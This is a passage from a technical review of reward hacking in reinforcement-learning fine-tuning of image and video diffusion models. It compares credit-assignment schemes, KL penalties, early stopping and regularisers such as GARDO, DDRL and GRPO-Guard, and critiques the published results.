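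Even this test wasn't fully independent of the training, because arena votes also supplied the data for Ban and colleagues' own preference model. If voters tend to choose vivid colour at first glance, the reward model learns that tendency, and new voters then approve of the result. Asking people to look for specific faults, or to spend longer looking at a set of images, could reveal problems that a quick vote misses. Pairwise votes also can't reveal diversity collapse, since each voter sees only one image from each model.

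### Using prompts unlike the training prompts

A generator can learn the quirks of a narrow set of prompts, so the test prompts should include different subjects, styles and sentence forms. Black and colleagues trained a generator for aesthetic quality on prompts about 45 animals, then tested it on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects. The aesthetic score also rose for both new groups, though less for the objects.

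This shows that the training effect generalised, but not that it was beneficial. The generator had learned to turn animals into drawings, and drawing a toaster in the same style would raise the same predictor's score. Testing on new prompts is most informative when the results are scored with a different measure. Su and colleagues did this by training on prompts from Pick-a-Pic users and testing on GenEval's questions about objects. GenEval would still not detect a drift towards photorealism, because its prompts are for photographs anyway.

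The test set should therefore include prompts that known exploits would violate, such as a flat illustration, an almost empty scene or a street without signs. These prompts can't reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. Ban and colleagues found their model's exploits by reviewing 205 failures of their best early checkpoint, in which garbled text and unwanted photorealism kept recurring.

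## Whether a finer training signal reduces reward hacking

Some researchers argue that giving every denoising step the same final score causes reward hacking. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim most directly, arguing that repeating one reward across steps lets the generator find shortcuts that raise the accumulated reward without improving the image. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the accumulated reward ranks images exactly as the final score does. Over 50 steps, a score of 6.0 adds up to 300 and a score of 5.9 adds up to 295.

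A stronger version of the argument is that the generator can usually reach a given score in many ways, some of which damage the images more than others. The early steps decide the layout and overall style, so pushing them towards a preference score can reduce variety. Once the structure is fixed, late steps can raise the score only by changing details, which they may exaggerate. When all steps share one score, it is also a noisy signal for any single step, so part of each update changes the weights at random.

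Suppose each update moves the weights by 1 unit in the direction that raises the score and by 3 units in random directions. After 100 updates, the useful movement is 100 units and the random movement is about 30, because random moves partly cancel. A finer signal would reach the same score with less random drift, but larger batches or a lower learning rate would too.

### Different rewards for different stages

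The method in *Explore or Converge?* is Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization, or SGPO. It divides denoising into three stages, using the signal-to-noise ratio and changes in how well the predicted clean image matches the prompt. Each stage has its own reward:

- Early steps earn more the further the noisy image $x_t$ is from the initial noise $x_1$, measured by $\lVert x_t-x_1\rVert^2$.
- Middle steps receive the final preference score, plus a bonus for changing the predicted image. The bonus becomes a penalty if the change makes the image match the prompt less well.
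- Late steps lose reward when the predicted image differs from the one the pretrained generator makes for the same prompt.

SGPO gives all the middle steps the same preference score and does not apply that score to the other steps, so it does not estimate what each step contributed.

To test for reward hacking, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared 12 other measures. Five of them are shown here. FID measures how far the statistics of one set of images are from those of another, and LPIPS serves as a measure of diversity. DPOK, an older method, combines a shared final score with a KL penalty, while TDPO gives each step its own signal:

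| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.514 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.243 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.239 | 95.15 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.242 | 63.31 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.232 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO | 5.967 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.244 | 49.36 | 0.653 |

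SGPO does best on all five held-out measures, but credit assignment may not be the reason. There is no FID for the generator before reward training, so its images were probably the reference set. If so, FID measures closeness to that generator, which SGPO's late-stage reward trains for directly. DPOK, which uses a shared score and a KL penalty, achieves about 70% of SGPO's FID improvement over DDPO. TDPO has a finer signal than DDPO but does worse on four of the five measures.

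The ablation with PickScore as the reward suggests that restraint also helps reduce reward hacking. Adding the late-stage reward to the middle-stage reward raised CLIPScore from 0.239 to 0.244. Applying the exploration bonus throughout, without separate stages, raised the held-out aesthetic score from 5.310 to 5.674, compared with 5.808 for the full method.

People preferred images from generators trained with SGPO to images from the original generators and from generators trained with Flow-GRPO or DDPO. Each comparison used the same prompt and random seed, but the paper doesn't say that the trained generators had equal PickScores.

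### A bonus for leaving the noise quickly

The same research group uses a similar early reward in a second method. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PAST*, give each step

$$r(x_0,c)+(1-\alpha_t)\,\lVert x_t-x_1\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha_t$ is a small network's estimate of how clean the image is. It rises from about 0 to 1, so the bonus counts most in the early steps. The second term is an intrinsic reward, because it needs no outside scorer. PAST also adds a KL penalty that grows as the image becomes cleaner, and it ends a trajectory early when further steps seem unnecessary.

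At an aesthetic score of 6.5, PAST was only slightly ahead of DDPO when both generators ran all 50 steps. Its PickScore was 21.84 against 21.72, its ImageReward 1.01 against 1.00, and its LPIPS 0.587 against 0.579. These small gains can't be attributed to the intrinsic reward alone, since PAST also has the KL penalty.

*PAST* reports a much larger advantage on FID, 50.19 against 95.15 for DDPO. However, its FID and diversity figures for DDPO and TDPO are identical to those in *Explore or Converge?*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence about these baselines. Human raters rated PAST above the other methods on structure, aesthetics, detail and two measures of agreement with the prompt, but the paper doesn't state that the rated generators had equal proxy scores. It also presents sample images as evidence that the intrinsic reward reduces hacking by itself, but its ablation found that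 the intrinsic reward alone can make training collapse.

### A critic that predicts the final score

TDPO, or Temporal Diffusion Policy Optimization, is the older method that did poorly in the SGPO comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, define a "temporal reward" for each step as

$$r(x_0,c)-R_\phi(x_t,c)$$

where $R_\phi$ is a critic trained to predict the final score from the noisy image. As in the later method of Liang and colleagues, the critic serves only as a baseline, so TDPO reduces the noise in the signal without rewarding intermediate images.

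TDPO also updates the network after every denoising step, making 100 updates per epoch instead of DDPO's usual two. To separate the two changes, Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 100 updates per epoch and the same learning rate. This version learned faster than ordinary DDPO but had worse held-out scores at the same proxy score, so frequent updates alone made hacking worse.

The TDPO paper trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards separately and plotted a held-out score against the training reward throughout. It used ImageReward to check training on the aesthetic score, PickScore to check training on HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check training on PickScore. TDPO kept higher held-out scores than both versions of DDPO and than AlignProp, which trains on the reward model's gradient. At aesthetic scores of about 7, DDPO tended to produce the same sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for prompts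 such as "shark", while TDPO's pictures varied more.

The comparison with 100-update DDPO is good evidence that a better baseline can reduce hacking. But it conflicts with the later SGPO table, where TDPO scored much lower than DDPO on ImageReward after training on the aesthetic score. The setups differ, and neither paper explains the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also report no human ratings, and HPSv2 and PickScore are too closely related to be strong checks on each other.

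TDPO-R adds a step that reinitialises the critic's active neurons (those that respond to at least some inputs) every ten epochs and leaves the dormant ones unchanged. This improved the held-out scores further, whereas resetting the dormant neurons, or all of them, made hacking worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that active neurons overfit early experience and that dormant ones act as a restraint.

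The result fits poorly with the idea that a more precise training signal prevents reward hacking. Resetting active neurons greatly increased the share of dormant ones, so TDPO-R's critic had fewer working neurons and probably predicted less accurately. TDPO-R still achieved better held-out scores.

### Training from partly noised images

*Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) keeps the final score but changes where training begins. Its method, Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), takes a finished image, adds noise up to a chosen step, and generates several new images from there. It then applies DDPO to the steps that produced them. The partly noised image preserves most of the large-scale structure, so training mainly changes smaller features. HRF uses three fixed windows of noise levels, while a variant, HRF-D,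 chooses the starting step by balancing reward gain against distance from the original image.

They chose this design after an experiment in which a DDPO-trained generator began each image and the original generator finished it. Most of the changes from training appeared in the early steps, which supports the idea that DDPO loses variety there.

The main experiments used a generator of faces that takes no prompt. The number in brackets is the Vendi score, calculated from CLIP features:

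| Reward | Untrained | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 5.11 (10.34) | 5.55 (4.55) | 5.18 (9.89) | 5.41 (9.59) |
| Small file size | 17.26 (10.34) | 5.30 (13.04) | 8.40 (11.92) | 5.20 (12.80) |
| Large file size | 17.26 (10.34) | 21.59 (8.63) | 23.81 (9.84) | 38.77 (10.30) |

On the aesthetic task, HRF achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain, although Barceló and colleagues describe the rewards as similar. HRF may have preserved variety only because it changed the generator so little. HRF-D is more promising because it achieved 68% of DDPO's gain with 13% of DDPO's loss in Vendi score. A DDPO checkpoint with an aesthetic score of 5.41 would have made a fair comparison.

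On the small-file task, DDPO and HRF-D earned nearly equal rewards and had similar Vendi scores. Measured on raw pixels, however, HRF-D scored 3.53 and DDPO 6.51, so HRF-D stayed closer to the untrained generator's 2.80. On the large-file task, HRF-D had a higher reward and more variety, but noise that enlarges a file can also make image features more varied.

### Faster progress towards the same flaws

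A perfect credit signal measures exactly how much each step contributes to the proxy reward, even when the step exploits a flaw in the reward model. If the reward model overrates vivid backgrounds, better credit assignment identifies the steps that produce them, so training reinforces those steps more reliably. The generator then needs fewer images to learn the exploit, just as it would for a real improvement.

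In the earlier example of colour saturation, true quality peaks when the proxy reaches 2. A finer signal would reach and pass this peak sooner, but the peak would still be at 2. A comparison at equal training time would therefore be biased against the finer signal.

DenseGRPO's results fit this account in part. Deng and colleagues used the same KL coefficients as Flow-GRPO and measured image quality on separate prompts with DeQA, which gave the untrained generator 4.07:

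| Training reward | Proxy, Flow-GRPO | Proxy, DenseGRPO | DeQA, Flow-GRPO | DeQA, DenseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 4.01 | 3.83 |
| Text rendering | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

DenseGRPO has the higher proxy score and the lower DeQA in every row. On GenEval the proxy scores are close, but DeQA fell by 0.24 with DenseGRPO and by only 0.06 with Flow-GRPO. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking on some tasks. In the PickScore run, however, ImageReward rose from 1.28 to 1.41 and the aesthetic score from 5.92 to 6.35, so the fall in DeQA doesn't prove that the images were worse overall.

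Two other explanations of hacking don't blame the shared score. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, blame the way clipping works in flow-matching models. If an update shifts a step's mean by $\Delta\mu$, the average logarithm of the probability ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\rho]=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}$$

The ratio is typically below 1, so steps with positive advantages rarely reach the upper clipping limit, and clipping doesn't limit overconfident updates. GRPO-Guard corrects this shift and evens out clipping and gradients across steps, but still uses one final score for every step. At comparable proxy scores, a separate quality measure stayed stable with GRPO-Guard but fell with Flow-GRPO. Developers can therefore reduce reward hacking without a finer reward, although this result suggests that the balance between steps matters.

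*Pref-GRPO* (2025) instead attributes reward hacking to group normalisation, which turns tiny differences in score into large advantages. With HPSv2 as the reward, the images became severely oversaturated at around training step 160 while the score kept rising. Hacking began later with UnifiedReward, whose scores varied more within each group. A finer signal could worsen this problem if the algorithm normalises each denoising step separately, as DenseGRPO does.

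### Paying for gains or for high scores

A method that scores predicted images can reward each step for the score itself or for the change in score. The theory of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, explains when such extra rewards leave the goal of training unchanged. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function of the noisy image and prompt that is zero for finished images. The algorithm adds this bonus to each step from $t$ to $t'$:

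$$\Phi(x_{t'})-\Phi(x_t)$$

Along a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel and the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(x_1)$. The initial noise $x_1$ does not depend on the generator's weights, so the bonuses change the expected total reward by the same amount for every generator and do not change which generator is best.

If $\Phi(x_t)$ is the predicted image's score $\hat r_t$, the final reward plus the bonuses gives exactly the step gains, so the guarantee covers them. Rewarding the scores themselves has no such guarantee. Suppose two trajectories start from a predicted score of 0.50:

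| Trajectory | Scores after each step | Sum of scores | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

B makes the better final image, but A has the higher sum of scores because its predicted image looks good early. A generator trained on that sum could learn to commit to a simple composition immediately, even if waiting would produce better images.

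The guarantee holds only if each step also gets credit for all later gains. DenseGRPO and the main version of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO credit each step only with its own gain. The score before the step then serves only as a baseline, so apart from normalisation, rewarding the gain has the same average effect as rewarding the next predicted score, with less noise. Deng and colleagues tried rewarding the next score directly, and this also beat Flow-GRPO. With either reward, the model can learn to improve the next predicted image at the expense of the final one, even though the gains add up to the total change in score.

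TP-GRPO differs from shaping in another way, because Tong and colleagues give turning points extra credit. In the earlier example, where the predicted score rose from 0.50 to 0.90, the credits add up to 0.82 instead of 0.40.

The distance bonuses in SGPO and PAST are not shaping terms either. For an image on the straight path between noise and picture,

$$\lVert x_t-x_1\rVert^2=(1-t)^2\,\lVert x_0-x_1\rVert^2$$

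The generator can raise this bonus by making the values in $x_0$ larger, which means stronger contrast when pixel values are centred on mid-grey. *PAST* states that intrinsic rewards usually leave the best strategy unchanged, but this bonus can favour a different finished image. The KL penalty in *PAST* limits the effect but does not remove the incentive.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test would train the same generator on the same reward model and change only the credit signal. It would then compare the results at several equal proxy scores, or at equal distances from the original generator, using held-out measures and blinded human judgement. None of the five studies of finer signals in this table meets all these conditions:

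| Study | Equal proxy score | Held-out evidence | Human judgement | Other changes besides credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGPO | Nearly, at 6.0 | 12 measures | Yes, without stated matching | Exploration bonus, pull towards the original images |
| PAST | Yes, at 6.5 | Preference, prompt agreement and diversity | Yes, without stated matching | KL penalty, shorter trajectories |
| TDPO | Yes, throughout training | Other preference models | No | Few, compared with 100-update DDPO |
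| HRF | Only for small files | Diversity | No | Early steps mostly left alone |
| DenseGRPO | No | Quality and preference models | No | Noise tuned for each step |

TDPO comes closest to answering this question, but its favourable result conflicts with the SGPO comparison and so needs an independent repeat. Branching at a single step would suit a new test because it isolates credit assignment without rewarding blurred predictions. Researchers could train one model with branching and another with a shared score, using the same KL penalty and several random seeds, and then ask people to compare images from checkpoints with matched PickScores.

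Without such a test, developers who adopt a finer signal have good reason to expect training to be faster, but not safer. They should inspect checkpoints more often, because the generator may pass its best point after fewer updates.

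## Restraining the generator during training

A developer can limit how much the generator exploits flaws in a reward model. The standard tool is the KL penalty, which increases as the generator diverges from a reference model, normally the generator as it was before reward training. The penalty slows learning, and several newer methods are meant to give the same protection while slowing it less.

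### What the KL penalty charges for

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two Gaussians with the same variance, it depends only on the distance between their means. At a noisy image $x_t$, the trained network and the reference network each predict a mean for the next image, and the sampler adds the same amount of noise in both cases. *Flow-GRPO* therefore has an exact formula for the divergence at each step:

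$$D_t=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\Big(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\Big)^2\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Training subtracts $\beta D_t$ from the objective, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step needs one extra prediction from the reference network.

With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the factor in front of the velocity difference is proportional to $(1-t)/t$. With ten steps and $a=0.7$, it is 0.018 at $t=0.9$, near the start of sampling, and 1.42 at $t=0.1$, near the end, so the same change in the predicted velocity adds 81 times as much to the penalty at the later step. The penalty therefore restricts changes in texture much more tightly than changes in layout and overall style, which depend mostly on the early steps.

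If the penalty applied exactly to the distribution of finished images, the best trade-off between score and penalty would be

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that a flaw in the reward model adds 0.3 to an image's score. The odds of such an image rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. If the flaw is a distortion that appears in one reference image in a million, it will still be very rare after training. But if it is a cartoon style that appears in 10% of reference images, its share will rise to 69%. A KL penalty is good at keeping out images that the reference model almost never makes, and much worse at stopping the spread of a style that the model already uses. The same formula shows what the penalty costs. A correct picture of eleven giraffes may be as rare in the reference model as a distortion, and the penalty holds back both.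 (These values of $\beta$ don't correspond to those in GRPO experiments, which normalise the scores first.)

In practice the penalty applies to the denoising steps. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, explain that the divergence between whole trajectories is only an upper bound on the divergence between finished images. The generator can therefore be penalized for changing how it reaches an image, even if the distribution of finished images stays the same.

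### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

The *Flow-GRPO* results given earlier for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium came from runs with the penalty, with $\beta=0.004$ for GenEval and text rendering and 0.001 for PickScore. The paper also reports a run without the penalty for each reward. The quality measures come from DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts:

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the reward | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
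|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

The penalty's effect is clearest in the GenEval runs. The runs with and without it both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the DeQA score for image quality fell to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward comes from a detector, the penalty is the only part of the training that protects quality.

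With PickScore as the reward, training without the penalty did not worsen any of these measures. The paper suggests this is because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. But the images became less varied. They converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. With the penalty, the pictures still varied. The paper shows this with sample images but gives no diversity score, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also acknowledges that the penalty did not prevent reward hacking on some prompts.

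The penalty doesn't preserve diversity under every algorithm. When He and colleagues, who developed GARDO, trained the same generator with DiffusionNFT on GenEval, diversity fell from 21.84 to 11.78 without a penalty and to 13.87 with one. The penalized run scored only 0.72 on GenEval at that point, so it had learned much less than the unpenalized run but still lost more than a third of its diversity.

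### Stopping early instead

Early stopping is cheaper than a penalty. The developer saves checkpoints and keeps the last one from before the held-out measures fall. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) gives results for DDPO at two points in training, with the aesthetic score as the reward:

| Training | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity (LPIPS) | GPU-hours |
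|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 18.1 |
| 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Stopping after 100 epochs gives 65% of the gain in aesthetic score for half the compute, and ImageReward is still above its starting value. The second 100 epochs bring ImageReward below that value and cause most of the loss in diversity. The paper also reports that ImageReward and diversity still fell significantly in versions of DDPO and DRaFT with a KL penalty.

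*Flow-GRPO* argues that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalized run took longer but reached the same score as the unpenalized run with much better image quality. The final results support this for GenEval, where the difference in DeQA at equal accuracy is large, at 1.24. But the published learning curves for the two kinds of run show only the trained reward, so the unpenalized generator may have reached 0.95 with fairly good images that then deteriorated while its accuracy stayed the same. Plotting DeQA against GenEval accuracy throughout both runs would settle the question.

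*iADD* (2026) compared methods by measuring diversity with the reward fixed at 0.38, then reward with diversity fixed. A KL penalty like the one in DPOK made training more robust against reward hacking, but it did worse than the paper's own method, which has no KL term. So even if the penalty is better than stopping early, it may not give the best balance between reward and diversity.

### When the reference model gets in the way

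A penalty for departing from a fixed reference model pulls the generator back towards its old behaviour even when the new behaviour is better. He et al. measured this effect with DiffusionNFT. Without the penalty, the generator reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 training steps. With a penalty of $\beta=0.04$, it scored 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200.

They also tested whether a penalty prevents the generator from learning something new. They trained it to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven, which the original model almost never managed:

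| Training for 2,000 steps | Trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The strong penalty did hold the model back. The moderate one slowed learning on the trained counts but made almost no difference with ten or eleven objects, so the objection applies mainly to penalties that are too strong.

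GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) makes three changes. The first is to apply the penalty only to images with suspicious scores. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward minus the average share it beats on two other scorers, the LAION aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 30% and 20% on the other two has an uncertainty of $0.95-0.25=0.70$. At the start of training, only the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty receive the penalty. This share grows by a tenth if the average uncertainty exceeds its maximum over the last 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth if it drops below the minimum.

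GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator whenever the divergence passes 0.0001, and at least every 100 updates. The penalty then no longer ties the generator to the original model and only limits how fast it changes. If the penalty covered all images and every round ran to its optimum, each reset would multiply the distribution by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. Twenty rounds with $\beta=0.04$ would then have the same effect as one round with $\beta=0.002$, and only the gate and the held-out checks could catch a slow drift into reward hacking.

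GARDO's third change favours variety by multiplying each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from the image encoder DINOv3. If two images each have an advantage of 1.2 and their distances are 0.05 and 0.30, their new advantages are 0.06 and 0.36. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gets no credit for being unusual. These distances are usually well below 1, so the published formula shrinks all positive advantages, though it shrinks those of unusual images less. He and colleagues nevertheless describe this as amplifying the rewards of diverse images.

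The main comparison uses HPSv3 as one of its held-out measures:

| Training | Steps | Score on the reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text rendering, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text rendering, $\beta=0.01$ | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text rendering, GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
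| GenEval, $\beta=0.01$ | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO without the diversity term | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learns about as fast as training without a penalty and avoids most of the damage. On GenEval, its final HPSv3 score is still slightly below the original model's. The ordinary penalty gives a higher HPSv3 score than the original model's, but a much lower GenEval score than GARDO's. The paper lists the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize, so they aren't independent evidence. There was no human comparison.

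The ordinary penalty in this table is also stronger than it needs to be. The baseline applies $\beta=0.01$ to every image, whereas Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval with $\beta=0.004$ on every image. GARDO applies $\beta=0.04$ to about 10% of the images, which also averages 0.004. The baseline doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation either. For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out this step at least halves the advantages, which makes the penalty relatively stronger. A baseline with $\beta=0.004$ and ordinary normalisation would show more clearly what the gate contributes.

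### Choosing a better reference

Part of the problem may be that the reference model is used at poor settings. Many recent methods train without classifier-free guidance, even though guidance greatly improves a generator that hasn't yet been trained on the reward. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a guidance scale of 5 raised Z-Image's GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667 and its DeQA score from 3.02 to 3.92, compared with no guidance. A penalty based on the unguided model pulls the generator towards that model's weaker images.

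*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) therefore uses the guided version of the pretrained model as its reference. It also weakens the penalty for low-scoring images, which need larger corrections, and strengthens it for high-scoring images, where hacking is more likely. Unlike GARDO's gate, this weighting needs no additional scorers, but it also restrains training on images that deserve their high scores.

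### Anchoring to real images

The usual penalty is a *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the trained generator's own images. The *forward* KL divergence averages over images from the reference distribution:

$$\text{reverse}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big],\qquad \text{forward}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\Big]$$

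The two penalize different changes. Suppose a reference model makes photographs and drawings equally often, and a distorted picture 1% of the time. One trained generator has almost stopped making drawings, and another often makes distorted pictures:

| Generator | Photographs | Drawings | Distorted | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Few drawings | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
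| Many distortions | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Forward KL penalizes lost variety much more than reverse KL does, because it becomes very large when the generator stops making something that the reference makes often. It penalizes new kinds of bad image less, because they increase it only by taking probability away from other images. So in theory, reverse KL should protect better against distortions.

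Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that reverse KL fails in practice because training calculates it on the generator's own noisy images, which gradually become unlike any that the reference network saw in its own training. The reference network's predictions for those images are unreliable, so a small difference between the two networks no longer means that the images are good. In one test, they trained a video generator with a large $\beta$ of 0.1. The divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in later videos.

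Their method, DDRL, replaces the penalty with the ordinary pretraining loss on a dataset. Minimising that loss is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence from the data. In each round, the algorithm generates a group of samples and computes their advantages as usual. It also takes an example $\tilde x_0$ from the dataset and adds noise $\tilde x_1$ to it. For a flow-matching model, the loss at one step is

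$$\lVert v_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-(\tilde x_1-\tilde x_0)\rVert^2-\frac{A}{\beta}\log p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t}\mid x_t,c)$$

The first term always applies to noisy versions of real examples, for which the correct answer is known. It doesn't require a reference network in memory. If the original training data isn't available, the developer can generate a dataset with the original model before training starts.

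Ye and colleagues prove that the best generator under their objective is $p_{\text{data}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, up to normalisation. This has the same form as the optimum for reverse KL, with the data distribution in place of the reference model. The proof requires the reward to enter the objective through the function $-\exp(-x)$; adding a forward KL penalty to the raw reward would give a different optimum. Their practical algorithm omits this function to keep reward scales comparable with other methods, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their experiments.

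The main evidence comes from video, with more than a million GPU-hours of experiments and ten thousand double-blind votes. These are the results for turning text into video with two sizes of NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 model, trained on the reward model VideoAlign. The vote margin is the percentage of comparisons that a method won against DDRL, minus the percentage that DDRL won:

| Method | Reward, 2B model | Vote margin, 2B | Reward, 14B model | Vote margin, 14B |
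|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.359 | −8.4 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.494 | −4.9 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.476 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 0 | 0.555 | 0 |

On the smaller model, DanceGRPO had the highest reward, but people preferred DDRL's videos. DDRL also won the study's other comparisons, which covered image-to-video generation and a second reward, though some margins were only 3 to 5 points.

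This is stronger human evidence than the other methods in this section have, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the forward KL. Training on a high-quality dataset can improve a generator by itself, and Ye and colleagues present DDRL as a way to combine such training with reinforcement learning. They report that DDRL also works with synthetic data, which is a fairer test of restraint because the data is no better than the generator's own earlier output.

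### Repairing the clipping

In *GRPO-Guard*, as described earlier, Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on probability ratios that are typically below 1, so that clipping rarely limits updates with positive advantages. The full formula for the ratio shows how large this effect can be. With $\Delta\mu$ as the old mean minus the new one and $\epsilon$ as the noise that the sampler drew, its logarithm is

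$$\log\rho=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

The first term is always negative, while the second is equally likely to be positive or negative. With $m=\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert/(\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t})$, the logarithm has a mean of $-m^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $m$. When $m$ is 0.1, the negative mean has little effect, and the ratio exceeds 1 in 48% of draws. When $m$ is 4, that falls to 2%. In a large image, even small changes to each value can make $m$ large. At a resolution of 512 by 512, Stable Diffusion 3.5 works on a compressed code of 65,536 values, so $m$ reaches 4 when each value's mean moves by 1.6% of the noise's standard deviation.

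Wang and colleagues found no ratios above the upper clipping limit in Flow-GRPO at any step. Ratios often fell below the lower limit, but almost always at the final denoising step. The ratio varies more at late steps, where the sampler adds less noise, so a single clipping range is too tight for late steps and too loose for early ones.

GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and the dependence on the noise level:

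$$\log\hat\rho=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\Big(\log\rho+\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}\Big)=-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$$

GRPO-Guard divides each step's loss by $\Delta t$ so that long steps don't dominate the update. The size of the gradient varied about twentyfold between steps in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5-fold with GRPO-Guard.

The experiments used no KL penalty. The quality index is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1:

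| Baseline and reward | Reward, baseline | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality, baseline | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Flow-GRPO, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| DanceGRPO on FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| DanceGRPO on FLUX, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

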